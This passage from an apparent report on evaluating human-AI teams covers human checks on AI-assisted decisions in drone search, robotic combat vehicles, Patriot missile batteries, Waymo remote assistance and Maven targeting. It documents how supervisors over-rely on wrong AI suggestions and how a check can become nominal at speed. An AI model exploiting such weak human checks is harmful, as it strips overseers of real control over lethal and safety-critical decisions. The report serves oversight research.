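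*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that gave both people and AI more room to contribute. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of items and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. An oracle would have reached 78.0 per cent, but the confidence-based rules the researchers tried did slightly worse on average than the better single source.

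People were less effective as a check on the AI when it helped them. In one condition, they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent, but on the items Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. In another, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and suggested answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Shi and colleagues do not treat these differences as proven effects of the assistance, but the similar drop with both methods is a reason for caution. Testers who show the drone operator the software's reasons for each mark should therefore score the operator separately on correct and incorrect marks.

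The task in these experiments was to answer questions, and stronger models will raise the machine-alone baseline. The 2024 results suggest that if people still make the final decision, synergy will become harder to achieve on tasks where the models outperform them. The minefield simulation also gave no assurance that a mixed team would perform between the levels of its two members.

### Experiments with robots

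Robinson and colleagues compared a human-robot team with the same kind of robots working alone in 16 real search missions totalling ten hours. The robots looked for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins. With an operator, they found more items, covered more new ground and went longer between safety-related events. Operators mostly let the robots work autonomously, but directed them towards promising areas and guided them through places where the robots tended to make errors.

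In routine conditions, however, the scores were comparable. The operator therefore contributed most when the robots needed help, and testers who used only easy missions could have concluded that the operator was unnecessary. Robinson and colleagues had no human-alone baseline, so their results show that the team could outperform the robots alone, but not how much the robots improved on a person working alone.

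Developers often want to know only whether a new version is better than the last one. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) compared human-drone search teams with and without a program that suggested what the operator should do next. Teams with the program scanned significantly more of the search area, even though it gave operators extra tasks. Operators also believed they could manage 7.54 drones on average with the program and 6.83 without it. The comparison supports adding the program, but it doesn't show whether either version of the team performs better than the drones alone.

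### Judging readiness instead of accuracy

In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes judging human-AI teams by whether they are ready to work together safely. Lee argues that people may follow wrong advice from a highly accurate AI, and that someone may score well on a test just by copying the AI's answers.

The proposal has three stages. In "Understand", people practise on selected failures to learn where the AI fails. In "Control", they learn when to accept, override or escalate its advice. In "Improve", the organisation uses new failures to revise training and rules. Testers calculate four families of measures from records of the person's initial decision, the AI's advice and the final decision.

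These measures can be used to explain how the drone team reached 68 per cent. Suppose the operator judges each image before seeing the software's verdict. Of the 15 casualties that only the operator found, she keeps seven and gives up eight after seeing that the software disagrees. Of the 25 that only the drones found, she accepts 16 and rejects nine. Including the 45 that both found, the team finds 45 + 7 + 16 = 68.

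| Family | Example of a measure | Drone team |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Regret: cases the team got wrong although one member was right | 17% |
| Reliance and interaction | Reliance slope: agreement with the AI when it is right, minus agreement when it is wrong | 0.10 |
| Safety and harm | AI-harm: correct initial decisions that became wrong | 8% |
| Learning and readiness | Change in the reliance slope between sessions | Needs a second session |

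The software is right about 70 casualties, and the operator's final answer agrees with it on 45 + 16 = 61 of them, or 87 per cent. The software is wrong about the other 30, and the operator agrees with it on 15 + 8 = 23 of those, or 77 per cent. The slope is therefore 0.87 − 0.77 = 0.10, so the operator follows the software almost as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. Lee recommends responding to a low slope with practice in telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The slope is therefore more useful to a trainer than the figure of 68 per cent alone.

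Some of the formulas need more work. AI-harm in the safety family is mathematically identical to "changed-to-wrong" in the reliance family, so listing both would count the same eight cases twice. Lee's "calibration gap" is the average distance between a person's confidence and the result, where the result is 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. An operator who is 70 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but has a gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. An operator with the same accuracy who always claims to be certain has a gap of only 0.30, and so appears better calibrated.

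Several measures also require people to record a decision before they see the AI's advice. Radiologists can do this, but an operator supervising four moving drones often doesn't have time. Having to commit to an answer first may change how people use the advice.

Lee reports no experiment and calls the framework a starting point that needs validation in each field. It sets no threshold for readiness, and Lee leaves open the question of when a user is "AI-ready". It is not yet known whether teams with high readiness scores have fewer accidents. The framework is best used alongside accuracy, which is one of its outcome measures.

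### Whether process measures predict outcomes

Process measures cover awareness, roles, control and collaboration. The existing evidence does not show that good scores on them reliably lead to good results. If it did, testers could rely on these measures when missions are too rare or dangerous to stage.

Situational awareness has the most data. Bakdash (2021) combined 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26, slightly below the 0.29 from the earlier reanalysis of Endsley's studies. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness appears to matter a great deal in some settings and hardly at all in others. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), for example, freeze-probe scores correlated moderately with task performance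 for some kinds of hazard, but only in one condition.

The evidence on role clarity comes from ordinary workplaces. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples with 35,265 employees. Role ambiguity was among the two sources of stress, out of seven, most strongly associated with poor performance, but the association was weaker in studies that used the 1970 questionnaire by Rizzo and colleagues. An earlier meta-analysis, *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance*, found only a very weak association. These studies mostly measured whether employees felt sure of their roles, so they are poor evidence about operators' factual knowledge of who controls a drone.

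Evidence on control and collaboration is patchier. Some intervention helps but too much can harm, so a simple correlation between the number of interventions and performance could be close to zero. In the Arizona State drone crews, volunteering information was associated with better performance, but sending more messages was not. *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) found that low-performing teams trusted their autonomous teammate less, but poor results may have caused the distrust. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* called for research into the mechanisms that link team inputs to outcomes.

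There are several reasons why a real link might look weak:

- **Ceiling effects.** If nearly every team finds nine or ten of ten mannequins, the results differ too little to correlate with anything.
- **Easy missions.** Suppose alert and inattentive operators both find 90 per cent of casualties in normal missions, but inattentive ones find only 60 per cent when a drone loses its link. If this happens in one mission in ten, their averages are 90 and 87 per cent, so a 30-point difference shrinks to three.
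- **A machine that carries the team.** If the software finds most casualties whatever the operator does, the operator's awareness can affect only the rest.
- **Unreliable measures.** Random error reduces a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 for awareness and 0.7 for performance, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.50 × √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30.
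- **Curved relationships.** Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, report a curvilinear relation between team awareness and performance, which an ordinary correlation can understate.

Bakdash concludes instead that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance and that major theories may need revision. Testers can compare the two explanations by analyzing difficult missions separately. If easy missions are hiding the link between awareness and performance, awareness should predict results much better when drones fail. If it does not, the problem lies with the measure or the theory.

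### What a sound comparison needs

The missions must leave both members room to contribute. Xu and colleagues dropped one set of questions from their comparison because the AI answered 98.3 per cent correctly, and Shi and colleagues accepted only tasks on which the AI they used for screening scored below 70 per cent. Drone testers should similarly include missions with smoke, hot rubble and lost links. But a test with only hard missions would exaggerate the operator's value, so testers should report results for each condition and weight them by how often that condition occurs in practice.

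The operators must resemble the people who will use the system. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through online task platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should measure differences between users instead of treating them as noise. They propose large trials with remote panels of users but report no trial results.

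Each operator should work under every condition, in varying order so that practice does not favour one condition. This removes much of the effect of differences in skill between operators. Testers must then analyse the missions as repeated measurements of the same people. If ten operators each fly 20 missions, and the results of any two missions by the same operator have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 missions provide only as much information about the average operator as about 42 independent missions would (200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)).

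The number of casualties testers need depends on which benefit they want to establish. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 60 and 68 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 560 casualties in each condition. For the difference between 68 and 70 per cent, they would need about 8,400, or 840 missions with ten mannequins each. Using the same recorded images in every condition would cut these numbers to about 290 and 3,100, if the members' answers overlap as in the example. Repeated missions by the same operators could raise all four figures.

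Few programmes could run the thousands of trials needed to tell whether a two-point difference is real. Testers can instead decide beforehand the largest shortfall they would accept, such as five points in exchange for fewer false reports, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

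## Field trials, operating records and accident investigations

In laboratory experiments, researchers choose the tasks and script the failures. Testers use field trials, records of everyday operation and accident investigations to learn how teams cope with real vehicles, bad weather and tired crews. These sources are more realistic, but they usually cover few crews, have gaps in the ground truth and lack a baseline.

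### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

In 2020, a US Army platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out armed robotic vehicles that soldiers commanded from inside a modified armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial. Eight soldiers trained as operators and gunners of the robots, first in simulation and then on the vehicles. Four robot crews then fired live ammunition at targets. Trained evaluators timed and scored each engagement, and the qualifying score was 70 out of 100.

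| Crew | Engagements with a qualifying score | Lowest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 7 | 89 | 689 |
| 6 | 7 of 7 | 85 | 685 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 0 | 600 |
| 7 | 3 of 7 | 0 | 299 |

The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Four of the five failures came from crew 7, the least experienced, which was slow to identify and destroy targets. The paper lists crew 3's total score as 684, but the crew's seven scores add up to 689.

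The soldiers nevertheless rated the robots poorly. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators gave the vehicle an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness and gunners gave it 3.50. Operators rated their trust in the cameras and other awareness systems at 26 out of 100, about half the gunners' rating.

The soldiers did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training, which explains how scores could be high while trust was low. The scores are therefore fair evidence that a crew can fight with a remotely operated gun, but poor evidence about the autonomy, which the crews often left unused. A log of how long each crew spent in each mode would have made the scores much easier to interpret. Similarly, finding nine of ten mannequins would be little evidence of how well the drone software works if the operator had flown every drone manually.

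The soldiers' caution may also have been justified. They dealt with technical faults, and for safety reasons the vehicles could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode. Brewer and colleagues attribute much of the reluctance to the early stage of development, but they report no failure rates alongside the trust ratings, so readers cannot judge whether the trust was calibrated.

The ratings are also less independent than they look. Gunners gave the robot's autonomous driving a low score although they had never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators influenced the gunners' score. The fractions in the published averages imply at least seven ratings from operators and six from gunners, but there were only eight soldiers, so some probably answered twice.

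Software counted perception words, such as "look" and "saw", in recordings made inside the vehicles during four gunnery runs. These words made up 6 to 8 per cent of the crews' speech in most runs but about 4 per cent in the lowest-scoring one. Four runs are too few to establish a link with scores, and a crew that finds no targets has less to say about seeing them. The count might still be an easy way to pick out runs worth replaying.

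### Trust trials in air combat

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, used dogfighting to study how far pilots would trust an AI system to fly. Its premise was that pilots who trust the software can attend to the wider battle instead of continually checking on the aircraft. Researchers at the University of Iowa put sensors in the cockpit of a jet trainer to record pilots' physiological responses.

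In the method DARPA described in 2021, a safety pilot in the front seat flew the aircraft by following cues from the AI. The pilot in the back, whose responses the researchers were measuring, had the impression that the AI was flying. This let researchers study trust before the software was safe enough to control a real aircraft. The pilot's responses are hard to interpret, however, because a steep turn raises the heart rate whoever is flying. A convincing study would also have the same pilot experience the same manoeuvres while believing that a person was in control.

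AI software later flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in 2023 it manoeuvred against a crewed F-16. DARPA announced this in 2024, reporting 21 test flights and saying that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, zero interventions would be consistent with a true intervention rate of up to about 13 per cent of flights (the 95 per cent upper limit). DARPA gave no trust scores, and a lack of interventions does not by itself show that the pilots trusted the AI.

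### The trials of 2026

The US Air Force is testing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot took control of one of these jets in flight for the first time. A month later, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the jets had flown in formation and practised attacking aircraft beyond visual range. The Air Force also planned to use the Emerald Flag exercise to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft on a larger scale, according to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026).

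The Air Force has mostly disclosed what the drones could do in these events, such as accept a pilot's commands and keep formation with other drones. Workload ratings, awareness scores, handover times and counts of pilots' corrections do not appear to be public. They may exist, since test programmes often keep such data private, but without them outsiders cannot use the flights as evidence of good teamwork.

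The best public information about pilots' workload is the opinion of Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, who told a conference in December that pilots could be overwhelmed by data once their drones' sensors are connected. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, adds that past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter and that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects.

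Fan-out measures could narrow that range. If flying the fighter took half of the pilot's time and each drone took a tenth (illustrative figures), three drones would bring the total to 80 per cent and eight to 130 per cent, which is impossible. Under the limit of 70 per cent busy time that Cummings and Mitchell cite, the pilot could handle two. The real shares could be quite different, so testers should log them before anyone settles on a number of drones.

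In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expects simulations and exercises to be the key to greater trust. Practice will probably raise trust whether or not the drones are reliable enough to justify it.

Published information about ground robots is similar. In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg tried using autonomous trucks, drone swarms, mine detectors and robotic equipment to break through obstacles. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reports that soldiers and companies collected feedback, and that a counter-drone turret fired only with a person's authorisation. The feedback should help designers improve the equipment. Testers would need other data to judge whether the authorisation gives real control, including how long each decision took and whether soldiers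 refused when the turret picked the wrong target. No such data appear to be public either.

### Disengagement reports

Driverless cars have produced far more operating data than military robots. For years, California required companies testing these cars to report disengagements, occasions when a car left autonomous mode. For 2017, the robotaxi company Waymo reported 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles, or one per 5,596 miles. In March 2018, the *New York Times* reported that Uber's test cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention. A gap that large probably reflects some real difference, but the cars drove on different roads and the companies may not have counted the same events.

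A count of interventions can mislead without a denominator. Suppose a drone operator intervenes 30 times in 100 flight hours in May and 20 times in 50 hours in June. The count has fallen by a third, but the rate has risen from 0.30 to 0.40 per hour. Flight hours may not be the right denominator, though. If the June flights were over dense rubble and the May flights over parkland, testers would do better to divide by the number of difficult situations the drones encountered.

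Even a correct rate is ambiguous, because the number of interventions depends on the supervisor as well as the machine. The table compares two illustrative ways for the same rate to halve:

| | Before | Better software | Less attentive operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Times a drone needed help | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Times the operator gave it | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 5 | 55 |
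| Interventions per 100 hours | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A manager who sees only the bottom row might add a fifth drone in both cases. Testers could distinguish the cases by looking for collisions and near misses, replaying a sample of flights in the simulator, or staging harmless failures and counting how many the operator catches.

Disengagement reports also gave companies an incentive to tell test drivers to wait before taking over, because cautious drivers who took over early made the car's published record look worse.

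California abandoned disengagement reports in new rules approved in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies testing with a driver must now report each time the driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. The state also requires data on immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Analysts will be able to use the mileage to convert the other counts into rates.

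The change makes the data cleaner, but they still depend on the supervisor. In the simulator test used earlier to score interventions, the drone operator made 16 needed interventions and eight unneeded ones, and missed four failures. The old rule would have counted all 24 interventions and the new one at most the 16 needed ones, but neither would count the four missed failures. In a car, a missed failure might still show up as hard braking or a collision. The new rule also discards information about the driver, since a rise in precautionary takeovers can be an early sign that drivers are losing confidence in the system.

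Companies must now complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before moving a light vehicle to the next. If a kind of failure never occurs in that distance, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is still about one per 16,700 miles (3/n for n miles without an event, provided that conditions stay the same). US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so this mileage can expose frequent faults but provides almost no information about fatal ones. The state therefore also asks for a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence.

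### Remote assistance

Once the test driver leaves the car, human help comes from remote staff. They usually answer questions or suggest a course of action when the car's software can't confidently determine how to proceed, and leave the driving to the software.

The public does not know how often remote staff help autonomous cars. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for this figure in its 2026 investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to give it. Markey is a critic of the industry, and his report treats remote help as a sign of weak autonomy, but a car that readily asks for help may be safer than one that guesses. Nobody outside the companies can test either view without knowing how often the cars get help.

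Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This ratio of one agent per 43 cars only sets an upper limit on how much help the agents give. It is not a fan-out of 43, because the agents do not watch 43 cars each. If every car is on the road and each agent helps one car at a time, 70 agents can supply at most 70/3,000 of an hour, or 1.4 minutes, of help per car per hour. Assuming an illustrative 30 seconds per request, the same ratio would fit 2.8 requests per car per hour if the agents never rested, or about one every two hours if they were busy a fifth of the time.

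The companies were more open about network delay. Waymo's one-way average is 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility averages 100 to 140 but reported a worst case of 500, and Aurora and Tesla supplied neither figure. A car at 30 miles per hour travels almost seven metres in half a second, so a late answer could be based on a scene that has since changed. Still, people probably account for most of the delay. In the driving studies described earlier, they took an average of 2.72 seconds just to resume control, more than ten times Waymo's overseas network delay. Regulators would learn more from the full time between a car's request and a usable answer, including the slowest cases.

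Testers need to know how often remote workers give the cars wrong answers. Every company assured Senator Markey's office that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, has since found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. This case shows that the software doesn't always catch such errors, but a single case can't show how often it misses them. Testers could measure this by deliberately giving the software wrong advice in simulation and counting how often it refuses.

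### Learning from accidents

Accident investigators can interview the crew, recover logs and reconstruct events second by second. They also know the outcome, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were. A weakness that led to one collision may also have been present on many ships that never collided, so a measure that detected it could not have predicted which ship would collide. Investigations are a good source of ideas about what to measure, but researchers cannot use them to estimate a measure's false-alarm rate.

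**The Patriot shootdowns, 2003.** During the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in its 2004 account of the inquiry that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats and neglected false alarms. Eleven days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

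The main failure was that the people formally in charge had little control, because they had little time and little independent information with which to question the computer. Their trust in it was also poorly calibrated. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

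Testers could have mixed false missile tracks with real ones in a simulator and counted how many false tracks the crews rejected within a minute. The proportion of false tracks matters because a test with mostly real missiles would have rewarded crews for firing every time. According to the panel, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the system misclassified one sortie in a thousand as a missile (an illustrative rate), crews would see 41 false missiles and nine real ones.

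Some of this was evident before the war. The panel noted that exercises had already shown that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly. Testers therefore had some evidence about the machine, but no measure of what crews would do when it was wrong.

**USS John S. McCain, 2017.** The destroyer's crew lost track of who had control, much as a drone operator could, although the ship had no autonomous teammate. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, describes how the captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both course and speed and ordered the crew to move the speed control to the neighbouring console. A sailor unintentionally moved the steering too, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although it was working from the console beside him. The captain then ordered the ship to slow down, but the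 crew at first slowed only one of the two propellers, which turned the ship further towards the tanker. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman reported losing steering, and ten sailors died.

Role clarity broke down, and the handover design had made it easy to lose. The steering was in a backup mode that let one console take control without agreement from the crew at the other. The NTSB also listed a loss of situational awareness as a contributing factor. Specifically, the crew did not know which console was steering.

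A role probe would have tested this by having an examiner ask each person on the bridge, after a practice transfer, who had the steering and who had each propeller. The NTSB found that several of them lacked basic knowledge of how to transfer control, and some had come temporarily from a ship with different steering equipment, so they would probably have answered badly. An analyst could have found the design flaw even earlier by asking what happens if a console takes control when nobody intends it to.

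In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reported that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who was supposed to supervise the car, had been looking at her phone until about a second before the impact.

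Awareness and control failed together here. No driver can take over in 0.2 seconds, so the arrangement depended on the operator watching the road continuously for hours while the car usually drove itself. For more than five seconds, the software detected an obstacle of uncertain type ahead but did not alert the operator, who needed that information.

Two measures could have revealed the danger. Comparing the alert time with the time a driver needs would have shown on paper that the alert could not serve as a safeguard. The share of driving time operators spent looking at the road would have shown whether they were supervising continuously. Each car already had a camera facing the operator, but the NTSB found that Uber's managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one a few months before, which was a natural time to repeat the measurement.

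Hindsight bias affects this case least, because researchers had known for decades that people supervise reliable automation poorly. A low attention score would have given Uber a reason to restore the second operator across the fleet, even though it would not have predicted which driver would crash or on which night.

### Checking AI-assisted targets at speed

Human supervision is also disputed in military targeting, at a much larger scale. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The immediate background was the US campaign against Iran, in which the armed forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence data and helps select targets.

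Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the US military used the system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that Project Maven claims a capacity of 5,000 a day. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the first day's total as ten times what staff could process before Maven.

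Supporters reply that AI finds the relevant facts and people still decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the region, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. In congressional testimony, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, recalled analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Tired people make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would count the mistakes of both the new process and the old one.

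Critics doubt that the final decision is meaningful at this speed. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until certain conditions are met, including that speed and scale stay within people's cognitive capacities. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that tests of AI models show little about how people use them under time pressure and within a chain of command, where over-reliance is a known risk.

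The published pace does not show whether people checked each target adequately, because it does not include the number of reviewers. Five thousand targets in a day is one every 17 seconds, which is too fast for a single reviewer. If each target needed 30 minutes of checking (an illustrative figure), the day's work would take 2,500 hours, or about 313 people on eight-hour shifts. A large military could provide that many people, but the number of reviewers and the time they spent do not appear to be public.

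Reviewers need enough time to catch errors, but having it does not guarantee that they will. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suggested targets are wrong and reviewers approve all the correct ones. Reviewers who catch 40 of the errors will approve 960 targets, and reviewers who catch only ten will approve 990. The approval rates, 96 and 99 per cent, are close, but the second group lets through four times as many wrong targets. As with the drones' casualty marks, testers would have to insert false targets to tell the groups apart, and do so in an exercise with the speed and staffing of a real campaign.

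Early tests of Maven made the usual comparison between the system alone and human analysts alone, so they did not measure how well analysts perform with Maven's suggestions. According to Just Security, the system correctly identified 60 per cent of tanks and human analysts 84 per cent, and the system's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Today's system is likely to differ greatly from the one tested.

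Accidents in the campaign do not fill the gap. A strike on a school in Minab during the opening phase has become central to the public argument, but officials have not publicly attributed it to an AI error. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation when the article appeared. If those reports are right, commanders overrode an existing check, which is a different failure from approving an AI's suggestion too quickly.

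Several bills in Congress would require some form of checking. A House bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). An independent source is better than a second look at the same screen because it can reveal errors that the software and the reviewer would otherwise share. The exemption has a practical reason, since a missile may arrive within a minute, but the Patriot crews who failed to catch the computer's errors were also working in missile defence. A Senate bill would require evidence that AI systems for the use of force make no more errors than trained human operators. Just Security points out that none of the Senate proposals comprehensively defines meaningful human control or states how much time a reviewer needs.

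Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress does not have enough detail to know whether a person is always involved in approving strikes.

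## Reusing measures from design to deployment

Field data are much easier to interpret when testers have earlier results to compare them with. If the operators of a fielded drone team catch 60 per cent of the failures that need human intervention, this could be normal for the design, or the latest software update may have confused them. Testers can tell which only if someone measured the same thing in the same way before the update. Measuring consistently takes planning, because the people, equipment and test sites all change between early design and everyday use.

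### Testing as a continuum

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes testing as a continuum in three respects: when in a system's life testers collect evidence, how often the system changes, and which decisions the evidence has to inform. Testing extends "left" into early research and "right" into the years after fielding. In 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office similarly advised testing earlier and continuing after fielding.

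Under the older arrangement, developmental and operational testers measured different things. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), Air Force developmental tests focus, at a basic level, on flight safety, and operational tests on tactics and operating concepts. A developmental tester might therefore record how quickly a drone obeys a command, and an operational tester whether the mission succeeded, while neither records how quickly the operator noticed a problem. The Department now wants testers to classify data by context and use instead of by the stage that produced them. A contractor's simulator result could then support a decision years later, as long as someone recorded the conditions.

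Early tests of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust are also critical to avoiding costly rework, according to *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the Department's companion guidebook on developmental testing. Yet Singh and Szajnfarber observe that testing has focused on the machine's performance and reliability, not on how it fits together with its operators.

Continuous testing relies heavily on automation, which suits tests of software better than tests with people. A computer can rerun thousands of software tests overnight, but nobody can assemble 20 rescue operators for every weekly update. The Department acknowledges this conflict between speed and quality. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) sensibly proposes using cheaper surrogates for team evaluation while a design is changing quickly, and real participants when a system approaches deployment or a new field needs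 a baseline. For the drones, a modelled operator could screen the weekly updates, and real operators could test each version that the rescue service plans to install.

The Department also warns that current policy does not always support continuous testing, that contracts may not provide for it, and that it "may be optimistic" to assume contractor tests, government tests and operator training will fit together smoothly.

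### A record for each measure

Among the benefits of its team measures, the Department includes reusing the same tools to measure control, situational awareness and collaboration throughout a system's life. Its section on those measures has no template for doing so. One practical solution is a measure record, a short document that fixes everything a later tester would need to repeat the measurement. Here are two for the drone team, with illustrative thresholds:

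| Field | Needed interventions | Knowledge of who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Control | Role clarity |
| Data source | Simulator events and the operator's commands | Probe answers and the log of authority transfers |
| Trigger | A drone reaches a point where it will fail without help | Five seconds have passed since a handover |
| Scoring rule | Correct if the command takes effect before the deadline | Correct if the answer matches the log; "I don't know" scores zero |
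| Threshold | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| Owner | Government test lead | Government test lead |
| Version | Measure 1.0, scenario set A, display 3 | Measure 1.0, question set A, display 3 |

The trigger is easy to overlook, but it can affect the score. If one tester asks who has control five seconds after a handover and another asks after a minute, the second will probably get better answers from an identical team. The version field also matters, because a score of 80 per cent on display 3 is not a result for display 4, even if the supplier calls the change cosmetic.

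The owner decides whether anyone may change the other fields, and should not be the developer whose product the measure is used to evaluate. The owner also needs time and staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the US military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That office does not maintain team measures for individual programmes, but its vacancies suggest that programmes should not assume someone will be available to look after hundreds of records.

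Testers should store raw observations as well as scores. If the log contains the time of each command, and not just whether it met the deadline, a later tester can apply a new deadline to old trials without repeating them.

### The drone team through five stages

Live, virtual and constructive testing lets testers bring in real people and equipment gradually. In a constructive test, both the operator and the drones are computer models. In a virtual test, a real person operates simulated drones. In a live test, real people operate real drones. The Department recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding the others as the system matures. The drone testers could measure needed interventions at every stage:

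| Stage | Operator | Drones | How testers know that a drone needed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Modelled | Modelled | The analyst writes the failure into the model |
| Simulator trial | Real | Simulated | They rerun the event without the operator's command |
| Developmental flight test | Real | One real, three simulated | They trigger the failure themselves |
| Operational test | Rescue operators | Four real | They trigger some failures and review recordings of others |
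| Service | Rescue operators | Four real | They replay a sample of flights in the simulator |

At the design stage, the first scenarios come from the list of unsafe control actions. One of these was the operator's failure to take control while the software holds a drone in the path of a helicopter. The analyst turns this into a scripted event with a starting position, a helicopter route and a deadline for the operator's command. The Department describes a case in which experts applied the same kind of analysis to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, and 49 changes were made to the flight test procedures. Some of the procedures for handover between human and machine were ambiguous. Such an analysis can therefore provide good scenarios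 even after the required checks are complete.

In the simulator trial, real operators face 20 events in which a drone needs help, and they intervene in time for 16 of them. This becomes the reference result. (All results for the drone team are illustrative.)

The developmental flight test checks whether the simulator was realistic. One real drone flies over an empty field, while the other three drones and the tower are simulated, so the real drone can "hit" the tower without damage. Suppose commands take 0.8 seconds to reach the real drone, but the simulator had assumed 0.2. At ten metres per second, the real drone travels six metres farther before responding than the simulator predicted. The testers check the simulator log and find that all 16 successful commands had at least a second to spare, so the reference result stands. They correct the simulator's delay before running more trials.

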